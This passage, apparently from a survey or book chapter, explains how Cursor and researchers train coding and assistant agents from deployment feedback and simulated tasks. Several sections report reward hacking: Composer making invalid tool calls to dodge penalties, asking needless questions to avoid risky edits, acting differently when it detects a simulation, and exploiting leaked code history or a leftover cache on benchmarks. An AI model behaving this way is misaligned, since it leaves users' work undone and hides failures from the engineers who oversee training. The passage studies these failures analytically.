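Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

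0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. It doesn't have to output an estimate of p, since training adjusts only what it shows. A developer who prefers a different threshold t can set the two rewards to 1 − t and −t, which gives an expected reward of p − t.

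Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there. If the reward ignored size, a model could raise its acceptance rate by suggesting little more than closing brackets.

### Fresh data every two hours

Cursor trains Tab by policy gradient, so the training data should be on-policy, meaning it should come from the version being trained. After an update, Tab may suggest longer edits or make suggestions where it used to show nothing, and no user has reacted to those suggestions yet. Cursor therefore has to release each version to collect the reactions it needs to improve it.

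When Jackson and colleagues described the system, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million would arrive in that time. In live use, Tab can't try eight different suggestions on the same programmer at the same moment, as GRPO would require. Averaging over millions of different moments helps make up for this.

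The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to 54. By this measure, Tab became less distracting and remained as useful. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the accepted suggestions were as long as before or how much of the code users later kept. They also don't compare the new model with the old one plus a filter like Copilot's, which might have removed many of the same bad suggestions.

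### Composer's simulated projects

Composer has a much harder job than Tab. To fix a bug, it may have to search the project, read several files, change some of them and run the tests. Tab's success motivated Cursor to build Composer, according to Cursor's *Composer*, but Cursor trains the model mainly in simulation.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the version released in March 2026. The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. They trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, with the model attempting each task several times.

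Each simulated environment is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that contains a project's code and the programs needed to run it. Cursor can start more than 500 of these machines per second on each of its clusters, and it can save or copy one in the middle of an attempt. A proxy controls the machines' internet traffic so that the agent's actions have little effect on the outside world.

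During training, the agent also needs the tools it will have in the real product. Some of these, such as searching code by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so the team runs a separate copy of the server software for training. A tool's format also affects how well a model uses it. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, report that OpenAI's models learned to edit files by writing patches, while Anthropic's learned to replace one piece of text with another. Either can use the other format, but it then needs more reasoning and makes more mistakes. Cursor avoids this action gap, a kind described earlier, by giving each model the format it trained with.

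The simulation deliberately differs from the product in a few places. Some training environments check the arguments of a tool call more strictly than the product does, which encourages precise calls, and others leave out certain tools.

### Rewards for more than correct code

The reward depends mostly on whether the code is correct, concise and well written. The team also adds rewards for clear communication and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. They had to add some of these during training, for example when the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments.

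Slowness costs the agent reward too. Composer's penalty for an amount of effort x, which combines the words it writes and the tool calls it makes, is

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where k and q determine the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty, so it costs less as the work goes on. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for instance, the first bit of effort costs ten times as much as the same bit after 99 units. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to answer easy requests quickly, but it can still work for a long time on hard ones.

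Small rewards like these could dominate training under standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, but four earn 1.00 and the other four, which were slightly slower, earn 0.99. The division turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had failed. Composer 2's training leaves out the division, so the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005.

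### Test tasks from real sessions

Live use also helps Cursor test its models. The company draws the tasks for its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' real work. As Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, a tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which provides both a task and a known solution. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in three public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual.

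In one task, an engineer reports that a job fails "after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The first attempt's error reappears after later attempts succeed because of a fault in a program that converts the code into an older form of the language.

Composer 2 solved 61.3% of CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the model it was trained from, 44.2% for Composer 1.5, and 63.9% for GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Simulated practice can therefore produce a strong coding agent, although these figures don't show how much of the improvement over Kimi K2.5 came from that practice and how much came from the extra training on code.

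### When the model recognises a simulation

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one. When it does, it behaves differently and tries tricks that might earn a better reward. Cassano gave no example and no figure for how often this happens, so it is hard to know how much it matters for Composer.

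Jain describes such a clue from a public benchmark in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The agent had to fix a bug from 2019 in jq, a program for processing data, and tried to reproduce it with the copy of jq installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began looking for the published solution. The clue would not have been there if an ordinary user had brought the agent an unfixed bug.

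The simulated projects also contain no programmer who reads the result, changes the request or loses patience. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* says that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. A model could play the user, but it would introduce its own errors, as the experiments with τ-bench's simulated customers showed. Cursor therefore continues training Composer on real users' reactions.

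### Why live training comes last

Cursor can't start with live training because people won't use a bad model, which leaves no user reactions to train on. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Composer learns in simulation to reason and call tools, and that live training can only improve a model that is already good.

Simulation also gives a clearer training signal. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor's training, said in the same interview that a simulated task allows 16 or even 128 attempts, which the trainer can compare directly, while a live request gives only one. In AgentGym-RL's experiments, comparisons across tasks worked much worse than comparisons of repeated attempts at the same task, which suggests that having only one attempt is a serious disadvantage.

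Live training also makes poor use of expensive hardware. In simulation, the model can generate new attempts while its weights are being updated on slightly old data. Live updates use only data from the current version, so the training processors sit idle for long periods while users work with that version. A failed live experiment also gives users bad code, rather than just wasting computing time as it would in simulation.

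### Five hours from reaction to release

Each cycle of live training, which Cursor calls real-time RL, goes through these steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to people who use Auto, the setting that chooses a model for them.
2. The editor records how they respond to the agent's work. One cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
3. Software converts the responses into rewards.
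4. The trainer adjusts all the model's weights.
5. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, to make sure it hasn't become much worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the next cycle begins.

The process takes about five hours, so users may use several versions of Composer in one day. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy even with such data, and they need large batches to make progress. They expect older data to increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

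Cursor hasn't published the reward formula, but it does explain how it judges other changes to the agent, and the measures resemble those in its report on live training. One is the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after a fixed time. The other uses a language model to judge from the user's next messages whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz write that a user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error message probably wasn't. Both measures let Cursor learn from people who never press a rating button.

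### Small gains in a live test

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and they were measured on people doing their own work, which none of the simulated experiments can offer. The first two are small. The post doesn't state whether they are relative changes or percentage points. If, for example, they are relative and 10% of users' replies had expressed dissatisfaction before, the new figure would be 9.7%. That could still matter in a product with so many users, since it would mean 3 fewer dissatisfied replies per 1,000.

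Cursor gives no number of users, length of test or margin of error. The margin of error matters because live reactions vary so much. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) collected feedback from over 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and trained a model to predict their satisfaction. Combining real ratings with predicted ones made the confidence intervals 40% narrower than in an ordinary A/B test. A similar analysis would show how certain Cursor's gains are.

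The persistence figure could also rise if the agent made only safe edits and avoided difficult ones. More of its edits would survive, but its users would get less done. This possibility is realistic because Composer did learn to avoid difficult edits at one stage of its training. Cursor doesn't report how many edits the tested versions made.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer gained reward in ways they had not intended. Both arose because some outcomes carried no penalty.

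In the first case, the training software discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. A proper attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call removes the example from training.

The model could have learned to make these broken calls without planning to, although Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. Training never rewarded a broken call directly, because examples containing one were discarded and had no effect on the weights. But each failed attempt with valid calls made valid calls less likely on similar tasks, which left more probability for other outputs, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Agent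 World Model, the collection of generated applications described earlier, avoids this loophole by giving a badly formed call a reward of −1.

The second case was harder to spot because a good agent should ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

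The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. If a kept edit earned +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept would average −0.2, so asking a question would score higher. A reward of 0 for doing nothing makes sense for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for a change, so an unnecessary question wastes the user's time and leaves the work undone.

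In this example, the agent would still make any edit that had a better than even chance of succeeding. For reasons Cursor doesn't explain, Composer's actual reward kept favouring fewer edits, however few Composer was already making. The share of its responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward to stabilise it.

### Whether real users expose cheating

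Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the product collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught, because real users have work to finish and will notice, whereas a model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score. They say each attempted hack in live training therefore serves as a kind of bug report.

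This argument has some merit, because some common tricks have no equivalent in live use. If a benchmark takes its bugs from old public projects, an agent can copy the published repair. A user's own new bug usually has no published repair, and if one does exist, the user will probably be glad to have it. Live tests also reveal problems that graders miss. Jain mentions cases where the agent's work passes an automatic grader but developers find it worse to use.

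Yet the two cases at Cursor don't fit the argument very well. The team noticed the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits. The reward already included users' reactions, and it had favoured the questions. Cursor doesn't explain how it discovered the broken tool calls, but here too the system for turning reactions into rewards had hidden the failures. In both cases, engineers still had to recognise the problem and change the training.

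Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking gives reason to doubt that the reward does capture what users want. Users react to what they notice. They will soon notice an agent that does nothing, but they may keep code that works today and contains a security flaw, or code split into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity score. User approval can reward even worse behaviour, as a later case involving GPT-4o will show.

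Users' reactions also vary with their experience. In a Cursor study of tens of thousands of users, acceptance of the agent's code rose by about 6% for each standard deviation of additional experience. With Tab, by contrast, junior developers accepted more. Experienced developers may write clearer requests for the agent or give it easier work. Either way, acceptance depends on more than the quality of the edit, and a model trained on it may adapt most to its heaviest users.

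Cheating in simulation can also be detected. At Poolside, another AI company, a model's score on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro jumped by about 20% over one weekend of training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) reports that the team grew suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and soon found that the test machines contained the projects' later history. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at detecting reward hacking in clear cases.

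Cursor caught its own model's cheating in the same way. Jain used an auditing agent to read the records of benchmark attempts, then removed the projects' later history and blocked most internet access. Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The stricter conditions may also have hindered some honest work, so cheating may not explain the whole drop. Cursor didn't need user complaints to discover the cheating. Developers can use other benchmarks, edit rates and audits to expose cheating in simulation or in live use, provided the model isn't training on those measures.

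### What the comparison leaves out

Cursor's results show that live training can improve a model that has already had extensive simulated training, but not that it improves the model more than further simulation would. Cursor has not published a fair comparison, which would train two copies of the same version of Composer, one on additional simulated tasks and the other on live requests, with equal computing time and engineering effort. It would then test both copies with new users and on CursorBench.

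The published scores don't show how much simulated and live training each contribute. Composer 2 scored 17.1 points higher than Composer 1.5 on CursorBench, but it had additional training on code as well as a new round of reinforcement learning. The gains from live training are on different measures, such as 3% fewer complaints from programmers, which can't be converted into benchmark points. Live training may mainly improve when the agent asks questions, how much code it changes and how long it takes, and do little for its ability to find difficult bugs. That would fit what Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital, that live training is the "cherry on top", but Cursor's figures neither confirm nor rule this out.

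### From Composer 2.5 to Grok 4.7

Cursor has kept expanding its training on simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Composer 2.5, from May 2026, started from the same Kimi K2.5 model as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. For one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, Composer has to rebuild it, and the project's tests check the result. The deletion wasn't always complete. In one case, Composer used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted function had looked like. Cursor discovered this with automatic monitoring tools.

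Composer 2.5 also received more precise feedback on individual mistakes. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then succeeds after hundreds of valid calls, the final reward hardly reflects the error. Cursor therefore inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates what the model would have done with it. For that turn only, Cursor then trains the model to act more like this without the hint.

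*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside company, tested Composer 2.5 and ranked it third on an index of coding agents and second on both time and cost per task. These results are good evidence for Cursor's methods as a whole, but not for any one of them.

Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division and released in July 2026, uses live data differently. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it showing how developers and agents work together. These records are off-policy, since they come from people and other models, but a model can still learn from them what real requests look like. For the reinforcement learning, engineers specified problems and how to check the solutions, and large groups of agents then built the environments. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* also reports that an old copy of Cursor's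 own code accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, a benchmark drawn from the company's real work.

By November 2026, the latest version was Grok 4.7, which scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, a harder version of the test, compared with 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes the model's progress to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, with more weight on problems that take many hours. None of these three announcements gives a new result for real-time RL.

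Longer tasks will also change what live training can do. When Cursor described its five-hour cycle, most interactions were short, and users typically reacted within an hour of a suggested edit. If an agent works on one request for six hours, the user can't react to the result within a five-hour cycle. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle again. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They also hope to adapt Composer to individual organisations, whose code and habits differ from everyone else's. Live data would suit this well because the organisation's own staff would supply both the requests and the reactions, but they would produce far fewer reactions than all of Cursor's users together.

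## OpenClaw-RL and DEAL: learning from replies, errors and single ratings

Cursor collects reactions from enough programmers to average out much of the noise, and its engineers decide how each reaction counts towards the reward. An assistant that serves one office has far less to learn from, and usually nobody scores its work. It still gets feedback after each action, such as an error message, a changed page or a user's request to try again. Researchers have found several ways to train on this feedback, but most of them tested their methods on simulated users. Much of the evidence about learning from deployment therefore comes from simulation.

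### Trying the wrong button

The method in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, needs no reward. It starts from recorded expert demonstrations. At each recorded step, the agent proposes a few actions of its own, carries them out and records what happens. For example, if the expert clicked on a blue shirt for $15, the agent might click on a red one for $30.

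The agent can then learn from these outcomes in two ways. In the first, it learns to predict the page that follows each action, and then to imitate the expert. In the second, the model receives the results of both actions and explains why the expert's was better, for instance because the red shirt is over the shopper's $20 budget. The agent then learns to write this explanation before taking the expert's action.

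Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments and with all three models tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, the explanations raised success from 17.2% to 32.2% in travel planning, but by less than a point in question answering with a search engine. In WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set. Agents that started this way also scored higher after further training with GRPO.

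Early Experience used only simulated benchmarks, and it depends on simulation because the agent has to return to any step of a recording and try a different action. On a real travel site, it couldn't do that after clicking "pay". The method also needs the expert's action as the right answer at every step. It is therefore useful when a simulator has no scoring program, but it doesn't show how to learn from a live customer.

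### One correction, two training signals

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues), released in March 2026, trains on conversations with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It learns from whatever follows each of the assistant's actions.

Suppose a student asks for help with a homework problem about how many lawns Sara must mow to afford a jacket and some shoes. The assistant gives the right answer, 10, under a bold heading. The student replies that this looks too formal and asks for normal sentences. OpenClaw-RL uses the student's reply in two ways.

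First, a judge model reads the assistant's response and the student's reply, then votes +1, −1 or 0 on the response. It is instructed to vote +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It should vote −1 if the user asks for changes or repeats a request, or if a tool returns an error, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. The judge can vote several times, and the majority decides. The student has asked for a change, so the response gets −1.

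GRPO would compare this score with the scores of other attempts at the same request. Here there is only one attempt, so Wang and colleagues use the score directly as the advantage. Training then makes every word of the response less likely, including the correct arithmetic.

Second, the judge decides whether the reply contains a correction that the assistant could have used. A simple "thanks" doesn't, but this reply does, so the judge condenses it into a hint, such as "explain the solution in plain sentences, without bold text". The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each word of its response if it had seen the hint. In the simplest version, the advantage of word yᵢ is

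Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | request, hint) − log π(yᵢ | request)

where both probabilities also depend on the words before yᵢ. If the symbol that starts bold text had a probability of 60% without the hint and 10% with it, its advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. Training makes it less likely. The number 10 might go from 90% to 92%, which gives an advantage of only 0.02, so this signal leaves the arithmetic almost unchanged.

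The full method compares the model's four most likely tokens at each position instead of only the one it wrote. It limits each difference to between −1 and 1 because a few would otherwise be extreme. The judge also writes three hints, and the system picks the one that best preserves the model's existing list of likely words. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the assistant needed 12.5 sessions to learn its users' preferences with hints chosen this way and 15.8 with the score alone. Random hints were no improvement over the score, at 16.1 sessions.

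The trainer adds the two signals together, so the correct answer still receives the −1 from the score. The hint makes the correction more precise, but it doesn't fully prevent the good parts of a bad response from being penalized.

### Training while the assistant works

OpenClaw-RL runs four processes in parallel: one serves the model, one runs the environment, one judges responses and one trains the model. For a personal assistant, the environment is the user's computer, which sends each request to a server.

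When the student sends another message, the server answers it immediately. That message also contains the student's reaction to the previous response, so the judge can score that response in the background. After 16 such samples, the trainer updates the weights without making users wait, and the server switches to the new version at a set point. The system doesn't collect training data from auxiliary requests, such as those that organise the assistant's memory. The experiments used eight graphics processors for a model with 4 billion parameters.

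To test how quickly the assistant adapts, Wang and colleagues had another language model play three users working on grade-school maths problems. One, a student, dislikes bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wants grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wants warm phrases such as "well done!". None of them states these preferences in the first message. The table shows how many sessions the assistant needed, on average, before its first response met a user's preference three sessions in a row.

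| Method | Three users share a model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which saves notes | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, which saves notes | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The hint alone was slow, probably because many replies contain no usable correction. The two signals together were faster than either one alone. But with a separate model for each user, training the weights was no faster than saving notes, and for the student it was slower (19.2 sessions, compared with 13.4 for Mem0). OpenClaw-RL had an advantage only when the three users shared a model. These users gave the assistant different kinds of work, so the request indicated which style to use. Two people who want opposite styles for the same work would be a harder test.

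The preferences also concern formatting, length and stock phrases, which are easy to learn and to overdo. Before training, the assistant's comment on one correct solution was "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote nine sentences, mostly praise, with emojis. This satisfied the simulated teacher's preference, but a real teacher might have asked for less.

Wang and colleagues also used the system to train other agents in simulated benchmarks. Adding a score for each step to the final reward raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 on maths problems solved with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in a computer's graphical interface. The graphical-interface tasks used for testing were the same ones used for training.

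### Follow-ups from real conversations

Real people write messier replies than these simulated users. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained on data from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations mentioned earlier.

Their method puts the user's next message into the prompt and measures how the probability of each word in the earlier response changes, without using a judge or a separate hint. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for only yes or no. With the complaint in the prompt, the words after "YES" become less likely, so training discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

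The training data came from 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 follow-up messages. The researchers used one set that others had selected because it contained feedback, and a random set of about the same size. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
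| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations brought gains of about 1 to 3 points, while training on the random ones brought smaller gains and a slight loss in maths and coding. The users' follow-ups seem to supply the useful information. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot's replies in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas learning from the follow-ups raised it to 46.1. Many of the replies came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

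These real users had been talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the trained models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model keeps improving as people react to each new version. The conversations also involved no multi-step work with tools. To test adaptation to one person over time, Kleine Buening and colleagues again used simulated users. After the model had 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge model preferred the adapted model's responses more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted.

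### Lessons first, weights afterwards

A method can use both notes and weight changes. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have the model write down lessons, then train it to behave as if it had read them.

1. The deployed model carries out tasks, and the users' side saves the trajectories.
2. The model reads the trajectories one by one and adds one or two general lessons from each to a growing list.
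3. A frozen copy of the model receives the list in its prompt and acts as the teacher.
4. The model being trained sees only a saved history up to some step and writes the next response. Training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The improved model goes back into use, and the cycle begins again.

Step 4 minimises KL( πθ(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | lessons, x) ), where x is the saved history and the words of the response so far. Training needs only the saved records because the model writes one response at a time and the response is never executed. This helps in deployment, where a company usually can't rerun a session on a customer's computer.

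Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games whose rules they had removed from the instructions. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes one box to a target. The table gives the percentage of games won in the first cycle.

| Game and model | Experience used | In the prompt | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | None | 7.5 | – |
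| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Raw trajectories | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Extracted lessons | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | None | 7.3 | – |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Lessons from Qwen3-4B | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Its own lessons | 23.8 | 31.1 |

The lessons helped much more than the raw records, and they helped more when trained into the model's weights than when placed in its prompt. The small model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model recommended strategies that the small one couldn't carry out. Later cycles brought further gains. By the third cycle, the small model's responses in Frozen Lake had shrunk to about 70% of their original length.

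These experiments involved no real or simulated users. The method uses no numerical reward, but the games' written feedback shows when a move hits a wall, ends in a hole or reaches the goal. A customer who closes the chat window gives no such feedback, so lessons from real service conversations would be less certain.

### One attempt and one rating

Users who are willing to rate an agent's work will rarely rate it eight times. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test around this limit in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*. In DEAL, released in November 2026, the agent attempts each task once, receives one rating and moves on to the next task. GRPO can't learn from this directly because it needs to compare several attempts at the same task.

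DEAL covers research and workspace tasks. The research part has 1,800 tasks based on 252 AI papers and their code. In one research task, the agent reads tables of results, runs an evaluation script and saves the outcome in a file. The workspace part has 2,000 tasks that use company files from an existing benchmark. In one of these, the agent turns customer-retention spreadsheets into a formatted workbook. Each part has another 200 tasks for testing the agent after it has finished learning.

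The source papers and code are real, but language models wrote the tasks, and a language model plays the user. The simulated user checks the agent's files against a hidden list of requirements, then returns a score from 0 to 1 and a written comment. An agent that produces no valid file gets 0.

Since learning should pay off while people use the agent, DEAL compares its scores with those of a frozen copy on the same T tasks:

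gain = (1/T) · Σₜ [ uₜ(learning agent) − uₜ(frozen agent) ]

where uₜ is the score on task t. An agent that learns slowly can end up better than the frozen copy and still have a gain near zero, because its early work counts too.

### Practising on a copy of the task

Tan and colleagues' own method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), gets around the limit by practising after the user has left:

1. Before the agent starts a task, the system saves a copy of the files.
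2. The agent does the task and receives the user's rating and comment.
3. When the computer is free, the agent attempts the task seven more times, each time in a fresh copy of the files. It doesn't see the user's comment.
4. The original, frozen model turns the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback into a list of criteria. It then scores each practice attempt against this list three times, and the median counts.
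5. GRPO compares the seven practice attempts.

The comparison excludes the user's score because the model gives higher scores than the user does. Suppose the user gives the first attempt 0.6, and the model gives seven attempts of the same quality about 0.8. If all eight were in one group, training would discourage the first attempt even though it was no worse than the others. Comparing only the seven avoids this problem because the model scores them all too high by about the same amount.

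Uneven errors don't cancel. Tan and colleagues prove that if the model's scores are off by at most ε after subtracting the shared generosity, then picking the attempt with the best score is better on average than making a single attempt whenever

E[ best true score among the seven ] − E[ true score of one attempt ] > 2ε

With ε = 0.1, for example, the best of seven attempts must be more than 0.2 better than a typical one. Practice therefore helps most on tasks where the agent's attempts vary a lot and the model can distinguish good ones from bad.

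The table compares SRE with three other methods, using Google's small Gemma4-E4B-IT model. CASCADE retrieves successful past cases as examples, and EvoSkill turns feedback into written skills, but neither changes the model's weights. REINFORCE++ trains on the single live attempt. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Research: gain during use | Research: held-out tasks | Workspace: gain during use | Workspace: held-out tasks |
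|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 0.0 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

SRE did best in every column, and it also came first with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. In the research tasks, both methods that change the weights clearly beat the two that don't. In the workspace tasks, SRE's lead on held-out tasks was small, and CASCADE came within 1.2 points of it without any training. REINFORCE++ ended up 4 points better than the frozen agent there, but its work during the 2,000 tasks was slightly worse on average, so the simulated user would not have benefited during that long learning period.

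The feedback also contributed, since SRE did worse when the model wrote its criteria from the task description alone. In a short test, SRE did better than the frozen agent even when 80% of the feedback was misleading, because the criteria also draw on the task and the files.

SRE needs only one rating from the user, but the agent must be able to repeat the task. It can repeat work on a folder of spreadsheets by copying the folder, but an airline's booking system is hard to copy, and the agent can't ask a customer the same question seven more times. In effect, SRE builds a small simulator from each real task. To use it for bookings, a company would also have to simulate the airline and the customer, which can introduce errors.

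### Thanks for a failed task

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when an agent that learns from its users' reactions misinterprets them night after night. The study ran 127 simulated deployments of up to a year each, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and only simulated users.

Each day, the agent attempts 30 tasks. A judge then decides which attempts were good enough to learn from, and at night the agent trains to imitate them. Most deployments used a small version of WebShop, with an exam of 50 separate shopping tasks to measure the agent's progress. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing which attempts to imitate. The table gives average exam scores, out of 100, after 14 days.

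| What decides which attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

Agents that judged their own work learned quickly at first and averaged 55 after a week, then lost most of the gain. In a year-long test, agents that judged themselves with the help of the user's words ended at 5, below where they had started, while one that learned from true outcomes ended at 61. Most of the change was in the simple skill of buying something at all. Agents did so in 19% of the exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but their purchases didn't get better. Agents whose scores collapsed had mostly stopped buying.

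Kongsilp then used a separate small model as the judge, which read only the user's request and reaction. This worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. With more lifelike users, three of five agents collapsed after the first night. In one case, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper ended the conversation with "thank you so much for trying to help me". The judge gave this the top score, so the agent learned to imitate a failure. Early mistakes are especially harmful because an agent may have only a few lessons on its first night. Across 20 deployments with such judges, seven agents learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less.

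A new version of the judge first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of complaints and polite replies from users who gave up for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. With the new judge, four of five agents stayed close for two weeks to those trained on true outcomes. The test favored the new judge, whose instructions included an example very similar to the shopper's farewell above.

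A user's reaction can't reveal what the user doesn't know. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can't see the company's database, so it often sincerely thanks the agent after the agent gets a task wrong. The judge read these reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, success over all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Real people can make the same mistake as the simulated customer, and participants in the Carnegie Mellon study of τ-bench often did.

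These results suggest a risk for OpenClaw-RL, whose judge counts a user's thanks as a success. The judge also counts a tool result without an error as a success, but a booking tool may return no error when the agent books the wrong flight. A company could reduce the problem by learning only from users' reactions to things they can check, such as the layout of a document, and using its own records to judge everything else.

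### Correct lessons that fade

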